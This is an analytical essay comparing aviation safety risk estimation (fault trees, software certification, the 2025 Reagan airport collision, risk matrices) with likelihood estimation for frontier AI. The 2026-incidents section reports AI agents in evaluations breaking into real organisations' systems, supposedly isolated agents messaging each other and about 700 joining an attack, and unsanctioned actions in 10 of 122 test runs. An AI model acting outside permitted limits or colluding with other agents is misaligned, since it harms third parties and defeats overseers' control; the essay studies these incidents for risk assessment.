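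Components are much easier to test. Demonstrating that a pump fails at most once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a manufacturer can accumulate by running 100 pumps for a little over four months. Engineers then use the fault tree to combine the results. This replaces one claim that nobody could test with several that they can, but it also assumes that they know how the components fail together.

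That last claim is the weakest part of the argument. If there is one chance in a thousand that the engineers have overlooked a fault that would destroy the aircraft once in 100,000 hours, this possibility alone adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour to the expected rate, ten times the limit. A calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ therefore covers only the failures that the engineers thought of. Confidence about the rest has to come from other sources, such as the ban on catastrophic single failures, the record of earlier designs, and monitoring in service.

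### Software has no failure rate

Fault trees work because components wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out. A software error is a mistake in the program's specification or code, and it produces the same fault whenever the triggering conditions occur. Adding a backup computer with the same program doesn't help, because both copies contain the mistake, so multiplying their failure rates would be meaningless.

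Certification handles this by controlling how companies develop the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which the FAA accepts as a way to show compliance. A company first determines how bad the consequences would be if the software misbehaved. Software that could cause a catastrophic failure condition is Level A, and the levels run down to E for software with no safety effect. Level A has 71 objectives, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. Among other things, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. At the higher levels, people other than the author must check much of the work.

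Level A also requires developers to test every decision in a program and show that each condition in it can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing only if the pilot has armed the system, the wheels carry weight and the wheels are spinning. That decision alone needs at least four tests.

RTCA's DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers cannot enter "Level A" into a fault tree as 10⁻⁹. The calculated failure probability for a system that depends on software covers the hardware and assumes the software is correct on the basis of its development process.

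The approach is defensible because careful requirements, independent review and thorough testing remove errors, and an invented failure rate would only make the total look more precise than it is. But nobody has shown that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, since the three-billion-hour test is as impractical for software as for pumps. The method also depends on correct requirements. If the specification for the slowing panels omits a condition that matters on a wet runway, developers can meet every objective and still deliver a program that fails whenever that condition occurs.

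### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet, operated by PSA Airlines, collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a published helicopter path along the Potomac River. When a helicopter flew over the eastern shoreline at the recommended maximum of 200 feet, a jet on the normal approach passed about 75 feet above it. The gap was smaller if the helicopter drifted west or the jet came in low.

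Aviation had plenty of data on this hazard. The table combines counts from the NTSB's final report with a count of pilot reports from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chairwoman's testimony to Congress.

| Record of airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 nautical mile apart and less than 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 |
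| Of these, less than 1,500 feet apart and less than 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 |
| Within 500 feet of a helicopter on Routes 1 or 4 | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 348 |
| Cockpit traffic alerts caused by helicopters | 2021 – 2024 | 5,328 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend, caused by helicopters | 2021 – 2024 | 78 |
| Pilot reports of close calls | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 |

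There were 944,179 airline take-offs and landings in the period that the first two rows cover, so the aircraft came within the wider limits in 1.6% of them. The 85 closest encounters make up about 0.009%. (The NTSB prints 0.004%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

#### Turning the encounters into a risk

Nobody did this before the accident, but the FAA's method allows a rough version. US airlines average one take-off or landing per flight hour, so the FAA treats rates per take-off or landing and rates per flight hour as equivalent for airline flying as a whole. On that basis, the closest encounters occurred at about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, well inside the Frequent band. How many of them would end in a collision is still unknown.

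| Share of the closest encounters that end in collision | Collisions per take-off or landing | Band | Expected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | Extremely Infrequent | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | Remote | 38 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | Extremely Remote | 380 years |

These counts alone aren't enough to determine which row is right, but the most optimistic one gives a rate nine times higher than certification allows for a catastrophic equipment failure. That limit doesn't apply to traffic conflicts, but an airliner collision is just as catastrophic.

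The band a risk falls in also depends on the denominator. Most of the 944,179 take-offs and landings involved no helicopter on Route 4. Runway 33 took about 7% of landings when aircraft were arriving from the south. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, only 523 helicopter flights used the northern part of Route 4, where the collision happened. If an analyst counted only landings exposed to a helicopter, the rate would be much higher and might fall in a worse band, although the expected number of collisions per year would be the same.

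An analyst at the time could have discounted the encounters in good faith. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of other aircraft by sight, and the radar counts don't show whether the pilots could see each other. Each safe encounter could look like evidence that this method worked. Homendy describes the same effect on the controller that night, who had seen pilots keep themselves apart so often that he probably didn't expect a conflict.

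#### Why no one made the estimate

The FAA's Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment system used objective criteria to identify risky encounters. It produced 874 reports for the Reagan area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff then reviewed these reports by judgement, mostly asking whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of them as a near midair collision. Over the same years, pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. The FAA's own ranking of data puts judgement last, below the kind of evidence the system produced, but reviewers still relied on judgement to classify the reports.

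There was also no agreed definition of "too close", so nobody could compare airports or follow the trend at Reagan. Price (2026), whose group examined the safety data for the NTSB, reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates of the number of encounters conflicted even after the accident.

One measure that did allow comparison made Reagan look safer than it was. Airliners carry equipment that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. Between February 2020 and February 2025, there were 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights near Reagan, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the equipment doesn't issue these instructions below about 900 feet, to avoid sending a landing aircraft into the ground, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. ASIAS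 analysts had noticed some risk farther out along the river, where the equipment still issued instructions, but the measure could not detect the danger close to the runway.

Other organisations had only part of the record. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and alerts but had no access to the FAA's radar-based measurements. The Army had no reports of near misses around the airport and didn't monitor flight data from its helicopters for safety. An Army official told the NTSB that Pentagon policy required such monitoring but that nobody had funded it. Helicopter crews often didn't learn that they had set off an alarm in an airliner, but one operator that did find out changed its procedures.

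Expert judgement gave the most accurate warning. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the Reagan tower proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots were for ground movements. It could not show that it had done the annual reviews of the helicopter chart that its own rules required, and it never turned the controllers' concern into a likelihood that a manager would have had to accept or reject.

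The NTSB named the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data as part of the accident's probable cause. It recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters. Calculating the likelihood of a collision from that database would still require a separate estimate of the share of close encounters that would end in one.

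## Likelihood in frontier AI: what is missing and what stands in for it

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, a developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but can express the estimate in almost any form. The AI Office accepts a risk score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers, words or both. The measure's examples range from a single label such as "moderate" or "critical" to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

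Aviation also accepts words in place of numbers, but the FAA ties its words to rates. "Remote", for example, means between one event per 100 million flight hours and one per 10 million. Measure 3.4 gives no rate for "unlikely", so two developers could use the word for risks that differ by a factor of a thousand. The percentage in the numerical example has no time period or unit of exposure either, so a 5% chance of an attack could mean per year, per model or per attempt.

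The Code limits this freedom a little. Developers must use estimation methods that are at least state of the art, so a developer that describes likelihood only in words may have to explain why it didn't use published numerical methods. Signatories also recognise the precautionary principle for risks that they can't yet fully assess from the available data. In practice, they agree to consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, which doesn't help them estimate likelihood when data are missing.

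### Why the frequencies are missing

Accident rates for frontier AI are hard to calculate for five reasons: nobody has agreed on a unit of exposure, no catastrophe has happened yet, attackers adapt, developers replace their models within months, and evaluations measure what a model can do rather than the harm it causes. Better record-keeping would remove some of these obstacles but not others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) similarly separates problems that science has not settled from those where organisations fail to do what everyone agrees they should.

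Frontier AI lacks a unit of exposure mostly because the data and an agreed convention are missing. Developers could count queries, users, months on the market or runs by agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer over many steps). The right unit depends on the hazard, just as the FAA counts flights for landing gear and hours for most other things. Runs are a sensible unit for accidents caused by agents. For deliberate misuse, the unit is attempts by people who intend harm, so ordinary queries don't count. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, nobody can count its use, even with better records.

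Aviation engineers calculate their rarest failure rates from tested components instead of observing them, so a lack of past catastrophes doesn't by itself prevent an estimate for AI. But nobody has such components for AI. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers fit a model's internal structure to data instead of designing it part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its behaviour. The catastrophe-free record is also too short to establish a low rate. At 95% confidence, supporting a rate no higher than λ per hour takes about 3/λ failure-free hours, so three years without a catastrophe show only that the rate is no higher than about one a year.

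Attackers who adapt are an obstacle in principle to estimating likelihood, because criminals, unlike a weak aircraft strut, respond when defenders change their methods. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group known for extorting victims by both encrypting and stealing their data. It now increasingly just steals the data. A survey they cite put the average ransom at $2 million in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. Cybercrime does have frequencies, but they go out of date quickly, and a kind of attack that nobody has tried has no frequency to update.

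The rapid replacement of models makes likelihood hard to estimate mainly for rare events. If users ran a million agent tasks a day on a new model, three days without a given failure would support a rate below one in a million runs. For anything much rarer, analysts would need records from earlier models, and these may be misleading. Airline regulators expect a new design to be at least as safe as the last one, whereas a new AI model is usually more capable, and so potentially more dangerous if misused. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the 40 hacking exercises in Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half in 2025.

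### What a capability score leaves out

A capability evaluation measures how many of a set of tasks a model completes, which is only one input to an estimate of the likelihood of harm. Research could fill part of the gap between measuring ability and estimating harm.

Murray and colleagues examined 24 cyber benchmarks as possible evidence for a risk estimate and kept only two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others because these used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI model for scoring. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that a model must detect, exploit or repair. Neither benchmark covers deceiving people, an important part of many attacks. For the ransom negotiation in one of their scenarios, they used Cybench because it includes cryptography, but they admit that it isn't a good fit.

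Better benchmarks would narrow this gap, and researchers could also compare what criminals do after a model's release with what the tests predicted. But they cannot run the decisive experiment for mass-casualty attacks, however much funding they have.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare their success rates on the same task. The Code lists such studies as an example of an evaluation method. Of the usual substitutes for frequencies, uplift trials come closest to measuring a factor in the risk itself, the change in an attacker's chance of success.

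Small samples are a serious weakness. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5.2% of those with AI models completed the whole workflow (roughly four people), compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (roughly five). The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial could not rule out that AI nearly tripled the success rate. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, again with a range that included no effect.

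Murray and colleagues add that trials are expensive, cannot use a spy agency as a test subject, and cover only models that already exist. Volunteers may be less persistent than real attackers. An uplift of 1.4 also has to be multiplied by the share of attackers who would succeed without the model. It matters little to the public if that share is one in a million, but a great deal if it is one in ten.

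### Asking experts

Where counts and trials are missing, researchers ask experts for estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a survey of biology and biosecurity specialists and experienced forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. Unlike the Code's "unlikely", these estimates specify a period and a severity. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests suggested that a model already had.

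Murray and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure for their cyber estimates. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated ten factors in one scenario at each of five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, and estimated again.

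The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some also misjudged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another. One participant's estimate with AI was three times lower than the starting value without it.

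Because such panels are slow, Murray and colleagues also prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. On probabilities, its answers differed from the human experts' by no more than 6% on average, and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than theirs. This comparison covers a single scenario, and the human experts may themselves be wrong. The FAA's objections to expert judgement (bias and limited experience) apply here too. Aviation panels can at least compare some of their estimates with later events.

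### One scenario, multiplied out

A quantitative risk model combines these kinds of evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method behind the cyber estimates, describes such modelling as still in its infancy. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still identified only a small number of publications as a foundation.

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each kind, they calculated annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimated these factors assuming that AI gives attackers no useful help.

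One of the nine concerns ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, by criminal groups of about ten people. The team assumed that about 200 such groups exist. It then multiplied by the shares that attack companies of this size (40%), that both steal and encrypt data (40%), and that get in by exploiting a software flaw (29%). About ten groups remain. For the success rate, the team divided an attack into steps that must all work. Nine of them can fail, with estimated chances of success between 50% and 90%, and together these give 6.4%. The result is

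10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year,

or about 128 successful attacks.

The team also estimated the 5th and 95th percentiles for most inputs. The table uses these for the number of groups, attempts and damage. Its ranges for the success rate and the total come from a rough calculation that treats the inputs as independent.

| Factor | Low | Best estimate | High | High ÷ low |
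|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | 7 |
| Success rate per attempt | 2% | 6.4% | 22% | 12 |
| Damage per success | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million | 5 |
| Annual damage | $8 million | $102 million | $1.3 billion | 170 |

Setting every input to its low value would give about $29,000 a year, and setting every input to its high value would give about $16 billion. Both are very unlikely if the errors are independent, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. In that case, the logarithm of the combined range is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the ratios in the last column. This gives a range of about 170-fold, which would span at least three of the FAA's tenfold likelihood bands. Knowing the exact number of groups would still leave a range of about 35-fold.

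Errors are not always independent, though, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about all of them. Murray and colleagues allow for this in their full calculation by drawing 100,000 random combinations of values, each taken from a single expert.

The number of attempts is an example of a weakly supported input. Police and court records suggest three or four successful attacks a year per affiliate, the term for criminals who rent ransomware from a larger operator. If an affiliate is one person, a group of ten would have about 35 successes a year. If an affiliate is a whole group, the total is three or four. The model uses 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate, which implies about 13 successes a year. That figure is between the other two but was not derived from either. This is a gap in the data that more complete police records could fill.

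Murray and colleagues also checked the total against an independent figure. They scaled up the ransoms in this scenario to all ransomware affiliates and got about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This makes the order of magnitude more believable, although errors in individual factors could still cancel each other out. No similar check is available for an engineered pandemic.

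### Adding the AI

The team then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI models of October 2025. Both the human panel and the simulated experts gave estimates for this scenario, but the published values for each factor come from the simulated experts, whose most likely figures were 12 groups and 215 attempts. Multiplying their values for the steps of an attack gives a success rate of about 11%, and the damage per success rises to about $0.9 million. Multiplying all the factors gives about $258 million a year, two and a half times the figure without AI. Most of the increase comes from the higher success rate.

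Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values in this way is statistically unsound, because the most likely value of a product is generally not the product of the most likely values. Their full simulation gives a most likely total of $103 million, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The similarity between this $103 million and the earlier $102 million does not show that AI made no difference, because the first is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a simple product. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

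In the simulation, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. The decreases are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. This cut off the high values and lowered the average even where they estimated little change.

The models also assume that attackers have the AI's full abilities and that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past a developer's safeguards. If safeguards stopped four attackers in five, a 2.5-fold increase would shrink to about 1.3-fold. A developer needs to know this effect to claim that its mitigations are sufficient, and a capability score alone cannot show it. But the estimate is too uncertain to support such a claim, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the figures for decisions. They consider them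 good enough for comparing risks and choosing which defences to improve first. That seems right, except that the comparisons rest largely on simulated experts whose errors may differ between scenarios.

### The incidents of 2026 as precursors

In 2026 AI developers began to accumulate near misses. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). These events are precursors of cyber harm and loss of control, because the agents acted outside their permitted limits against real systems. They provide very little evidence about the likelihood of a biological attack.

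METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face breach. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because the agents were in contact, their actions were not independent, and the breach is better treated as one event than as evidence that 58% of agents (700 of 1,200) misbehave. Estimating how often such breaches happen would require the number of comparable evaluations, which the count of agents doesn't provide. If there had been one breach in 100 evaluations, for example, the rate would be 1%, with a 95% range from about 0.03% to 5%.

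In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, published a count of unsanctioned actions along with the number of runs it covered. It reported 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. Counting actions instead gives 0.16 per run, but the affected runs averaged nearly two each, so one unsanctioned action may make another more likely. The rate depends on the unit chosen, as it does with the FAA's flights and hours.

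That 8.2% applies to the models, tasks and permissions in those runs. Agents doing office work may have fewer reasons to attack anything than agents in a hacking test, but they may have more open access to the internet, which would make any misstep easier. Without data from ordinary use, it isn't clear whether the rate there would be higher or lower than in the tests.

To estimate the likelihood of severe harm from this rate, an analyst would also need to know what share of unsanctioned actions cause such harm. Suppose that agents made 10 million similar runs a year, so that about 820,000 included an unsanctioned action. If one in a million of those caused severe harm, it would happen almost every year, but if one in a billion did, it would happen about once in 1,200 years. The 122 runs are too few to distinguish these cases, since the absence of severe harm among them shows only that its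 rate is below about 2.5% per run. The radar records near Reagan airport had the same gap, but aviation analysts could at least have studied how close the aircraft came and how often pilots saw each other.

Under the Code, developers must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and a near miss that suggests a model's risk is unacceptable is a reason to reassess the whole framework. The drafters also warn that evidence may be scattered or overwritten before a company notices an incident, so developers have to keep records in advance. To produce useful rates, developers would also have to agree on what counts as an unsanctioned action, log every run, and publish the number of runs and the number of unsanctioned actions. With 10,000 independent runs, the 8.2% would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. Estimating the share of unsanctioned actions that would end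 in disaster would still require a model of the remaining steps or expert judgement.

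## How a risk matrix turns two scales into one decision

Each cell of a risk matrix has a risk level assigned in advance, so an assessor who has rated a hazard's severity and likelihood can look up whether the risk is acceptable. ICAO's safety management panel calls the matrix the most used way of assessing safety risk in aviation and some other fields (*Use of the Risk Matrix*, 2023).

### ICAO's 25 cells

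The example risk matrix in ICAO's 2018 manual has five classes each for likelihood and severity. Likelihood runs from 5, for events "likely to occur many times", to 1, for those that are "almost inconceivable". Severity runs from A (Catastrophic) to E (Negligible). The number and letter together form an index, so an Occasional event with a Hazardous outcome is 4B. A second table sorts the indexes into three regions, and the grid below combines the two tables.

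| Likelihood | Catastrophic (A) | Hazardous (B) | Major (C) | Minor (D) | Negligible (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (5) | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Occasional (4) | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Remote (3) | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| Improbable (2) | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
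| Extremely improbable (1) | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

In ICAO's example matrix, no catastrophic risk falls in the acceptable region, where risks need no further work. Even the least likely, 1A, is rated tolerable, whereas the least likely risk in every other severity column is acceptable. ICAO lets each organisation draw its own regions, but it wants the highest level of management to choose them, write them down and review them periodically.

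### One hazard, before and after

ICAO illustrates the method with an airline that parked its aircraft during the COVID-19 pandemic. The airline didn't follow the manufacturer's instructions for long storage, and it furloughed many of the staff who track maintenance. It now wants to fly the aircraft again, but inspections are overdue and some parts are past their permitted life. ICAO rates the likelihood Occasional (4) and the severity Hazardous (B), so the risk is 4B, which is intolerable.

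The airline can bring the staff back, complete the overdue maintenance, make a test flight before carrying passengers, and at first fly the aircraft only to places where mechanics are available. ICAO expects these measures to move the risk into the tolerable region or even the acceptable one, but doesn't name a final cell. If they made a hazardous malfunction Improbable, the risk would drop two rows to 2B, which is tolerable. If they also limited the outcome to Minor, it would move two columns to 2D, which is acceptable. The airline can't claim the lower rating early. If a measure depends on training, for example, ICAO keeps the likelihood at its old value until the last person has finished the course.

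ICAO says it chose the 4B rating without data, to demonstrate the method. The example also rates the likelihood of one event and the severity of another, which is an easy mistake to make with a matrix. ICAO bases the likelihood on the chance of a malfunction on the first flight, which it calls very high, and the severity on what a malfunction could lead to. The likelihood in the index should be that of the hazardous outcome itself, which may be much lower because most malfunctions do not end in one.

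### The FAA's redesign

The FAA redesigned its matrices in the 2023 order. Severity still has five classes, but likelihood has a continuous logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold change covers the same distance and seven bands are marked. Analysts plot a point for each effect of a hazard, and the worst point sets the hazard's risk level, which is high if that point is in the red region and medium if it is in the yellow.

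The continuous scale keeps information that ICAO's boxes lose. An analyst who estimates a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour can see that the point is just below the top of the Remote band, where a small error would move it into the next one. The analyst can also see when a point is close enough to a colour boundary to need the FAA's check on cumulative probability, which adds in the probabilities of all worse effects. Suppose a hazard has a 6 × 10⁻⁸ chance of a Major effect and a 5 × 10⁻⁸ chance of a Hazardous one. Both are Remote, but the chance of an effect that is at least Major is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is Extremely Infrequent. Without the check, a team could make a hazard look safer by splitting its outcomes across several columns.

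The FAA also has separate matrices for commercial and general aviation. The commercial matrix covers large air transport operations and aircraft with ten or more seats, and the FAA set its colour boundaries using accident data from scheduled airlines and similar carriers. The other matrix covers everything else, including small commuter aircraft. Private flying has a much worse accident record than the airlines, so a single set of boundaries would be either too strict for private flying or too lax for airlines. With two matrices, a passenger on a nine-seat commuter flight is protected by a different standard from a passenger on an airliner.

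Accident data give the boundaries a basis that outsiders can examine, which ICAO's example lacks. Using these data also ties the standard to past performance, as the one-in-a-billion limit for equipment does.

### When the smaller risk gets the higher rating

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox is the best-known critic of risk matrices. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he argued that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of hazards and can give a smaller risk a higher rating. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military matrix.

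One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks fall in the top likelihood class. An ounce is Negligible in severity, so the first risk is medium, while ten pounds is Marginal or worse, so the second is high. But the first machine loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. A manager who fixed the high risk first would therefore be fixing the smaller leak first.

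The example assumes that harm is proportional to weight. Ten pounds of fuel reaching a river at once might do more damage than drips that a mechanic wipes up, and then the matrix would be right. Even so, the first leak happens 840 times as often as the second, and the matrix can't show that difference because its top likelihood class has no upper limit.

Errors of this kind become systematic when more severe events are also rarer, as they usually are in a well-managed industry. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out Cox's proof, which uses a four-cell grid. Severity and frequency run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk is high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Now suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity.

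| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

Hazard B carries four times the risk of hazard A but gets the lower rating. The matrix also misranks every other pair of one medium and one low hazard on this line, because the product of probability and severity is below 0.125 throughout the medium cells and at least 0.125 throughout the low one. A coin toss would rank such a pair correctly half the time, which is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

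Vatanpour and colleagues looked for this fault in real data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. But the matrix ranked all the observed low and medium risks correctly, and the researchers could reproduce the error Cox described only by adding four artificial data points. They concluded that a matrix should inform a decision but not drive it.

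Their data also show **range compression**, where very different risks get the same label. The calculated risks in the low category ran from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. ICAO's example has a milder form of this problem. If hazards fell evenly across its 25 cells, 37% of pairs would land in the same region, and a manager could not use the colours to choose between them.

The study, like much of this criticism, judges the matrix against a calculation whose inputs may be wrong. To calculate a "true" risk, Vatanpour and colleagues gave each severity class a number, from 10 for a trivial infection to 100,000 for HIV. The TT virus, which they put in the lowest severity class, then scores 3 and HIV scores 0.1, although few doctors would rather remove the TT virus from the blood supply than HIV.

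### Cox's rules and ICAO's grid

Cox also proved what a consistent matrix must look like if risk means probability multiplied by severity. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. On a graph of probability against severity, points of equal risk form a curve that slopes downwards. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow that curve, and some cells must contain both larger and smaller risks than those in neighbouring cells.

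Perfect agreement is therefore impossible, and Cox asked for three weaker properties:

- Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one.
- Small increases in probability and severity cannot take a risk from green to red without passing through another colour.
- As far as the grid allows, equal risks get the same colour at the two extremes.

From these he derived that every cell in the lowest row and lowest column must be green, and that the row and column next to them cannot contain any red. A three-colour grid of 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 cells then has only one possible colouring.

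ICAO's grid satisfies the second half of this rule but violates the first half in three cells. Cox's rule would make 1A, 4E and 5E acceptable, but ICAO classes them as tolerable. For 1A, this happens because the lowest likelihood class extends down to zero, so it includes catastrophes so improbable that their expected harm is smaller than that of risks ICAO accepts. The FAA limits this problem by setting a lower limit of one in 100 billion on its lowest band.

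ICAO's colouring isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Multiplying treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths as equal to one certain death, and a regulator may reasonably want managers to keep watching the first. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) uses decision theory to argue that risk depends on how the decision maker values the outcomes, as well as their size and probability, and that colours chosen by somebody else are meaningless. That may be true for a private investor, but in aviation the passengers bear most of the risk. The FAA fixed its boundaries centrally so that whether a risk is acceptable would not depend on a manager's own tolerance for other people's danger.

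Numbering the classes adds another source of error. Krisper points out that the classes have an order but no size, so multiplying "3" by "2" has no more meaning than multiplying "remote" by "major". ICAO's use of letters for severity discourages such multiplication. According to Wolters Kluwer, a software vendor, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on safety management appears to multiply the numbers, which implies that one risk can be exactly twice another.

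The direction of the numbering can change how hazards rank, according to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) of a review of 30 industry papers. If a company multiplies severity by likelihood, a hazard with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, and one with severity 2 and likelihood 3 scores 6, so the second looks worse. If the company instead numbers its classes from 5 down to 1, so that low scores mean high risk, the same hazards score 5 and 12, and the first looks worse.

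### Different people, different cells

The matrix's decision depends on assessors putting a hazard in the right row and column, and without numerical definitions they often can't agree on where it belongs. ICAO warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. One of its examples of customised scales equates an event in 10,000 flights with "once per week", which is true for an airline with about 1,400 flights a day but not for one with 20. Inspectors often find that an airline has copied another company's matrix or bought the same one from the same consultant.

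The severity rating can also influence the likelihood rating. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports an experiment in which weather forecasters in Southeast Asia who judged an event more severe also judged it more likely. The pattern held in every country studied, whether or not the forecasters had experience with risk matrices, and the test statistics suggest roughly 200 participants. An assessor with this habit counts severity twice, once in each scale. The forecasters weren't rating aircraft hazards, so the effect may be larger or smaller in aviation, but nothing in ICAO's grid would prevent it.

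People also misread small probabilities. Wall cites research suggesting that they treat anything from 0 to about 5% as zero. All the FAA's bands except the top one lie far below 5%, so an assessor relying only on intuition would have little basis for choosing between them.

Some ratings are dishonest. ICAO reports that assessors sometimes decide in advance that a risk belongs in the green region, then "cook" the definitions or data until it lands there, so that nobody has to act. Others consider only a harmless outcome when a more serious one is realistic. ICAO recommends written definitions, trained staff, team assessment, and a record of every assumption.

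### Is it only meant for discussion?

Defenders of matrices reply that critics judge them by the wrong standard. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant whose article ICAO recommends, says that a matrix gets people to discuss a risk, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. The FAA likewise describes its matrix as a tool for communication between offices.

The defence that a matrix is only for discussion works for a workshop choosing which of forty hazards to examine first, where a wrong rating wastes some time and a later analysis can correct it. But ICAO and the FAA also use the colours to determine whether an activity may continue, and the FAA uses them to determine how senior the person accepting the risk must be. Errors in the colours then have direct consequences, so the defence fails. Krisper wants to replace matrices with simulations that use ranges of probability and loss. Small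 airlines may lack the data and staff for that, so they would gain more from numerical class definitions and a rule that borderline cases get a fuller analysis.

### Scoring the barriers that remained

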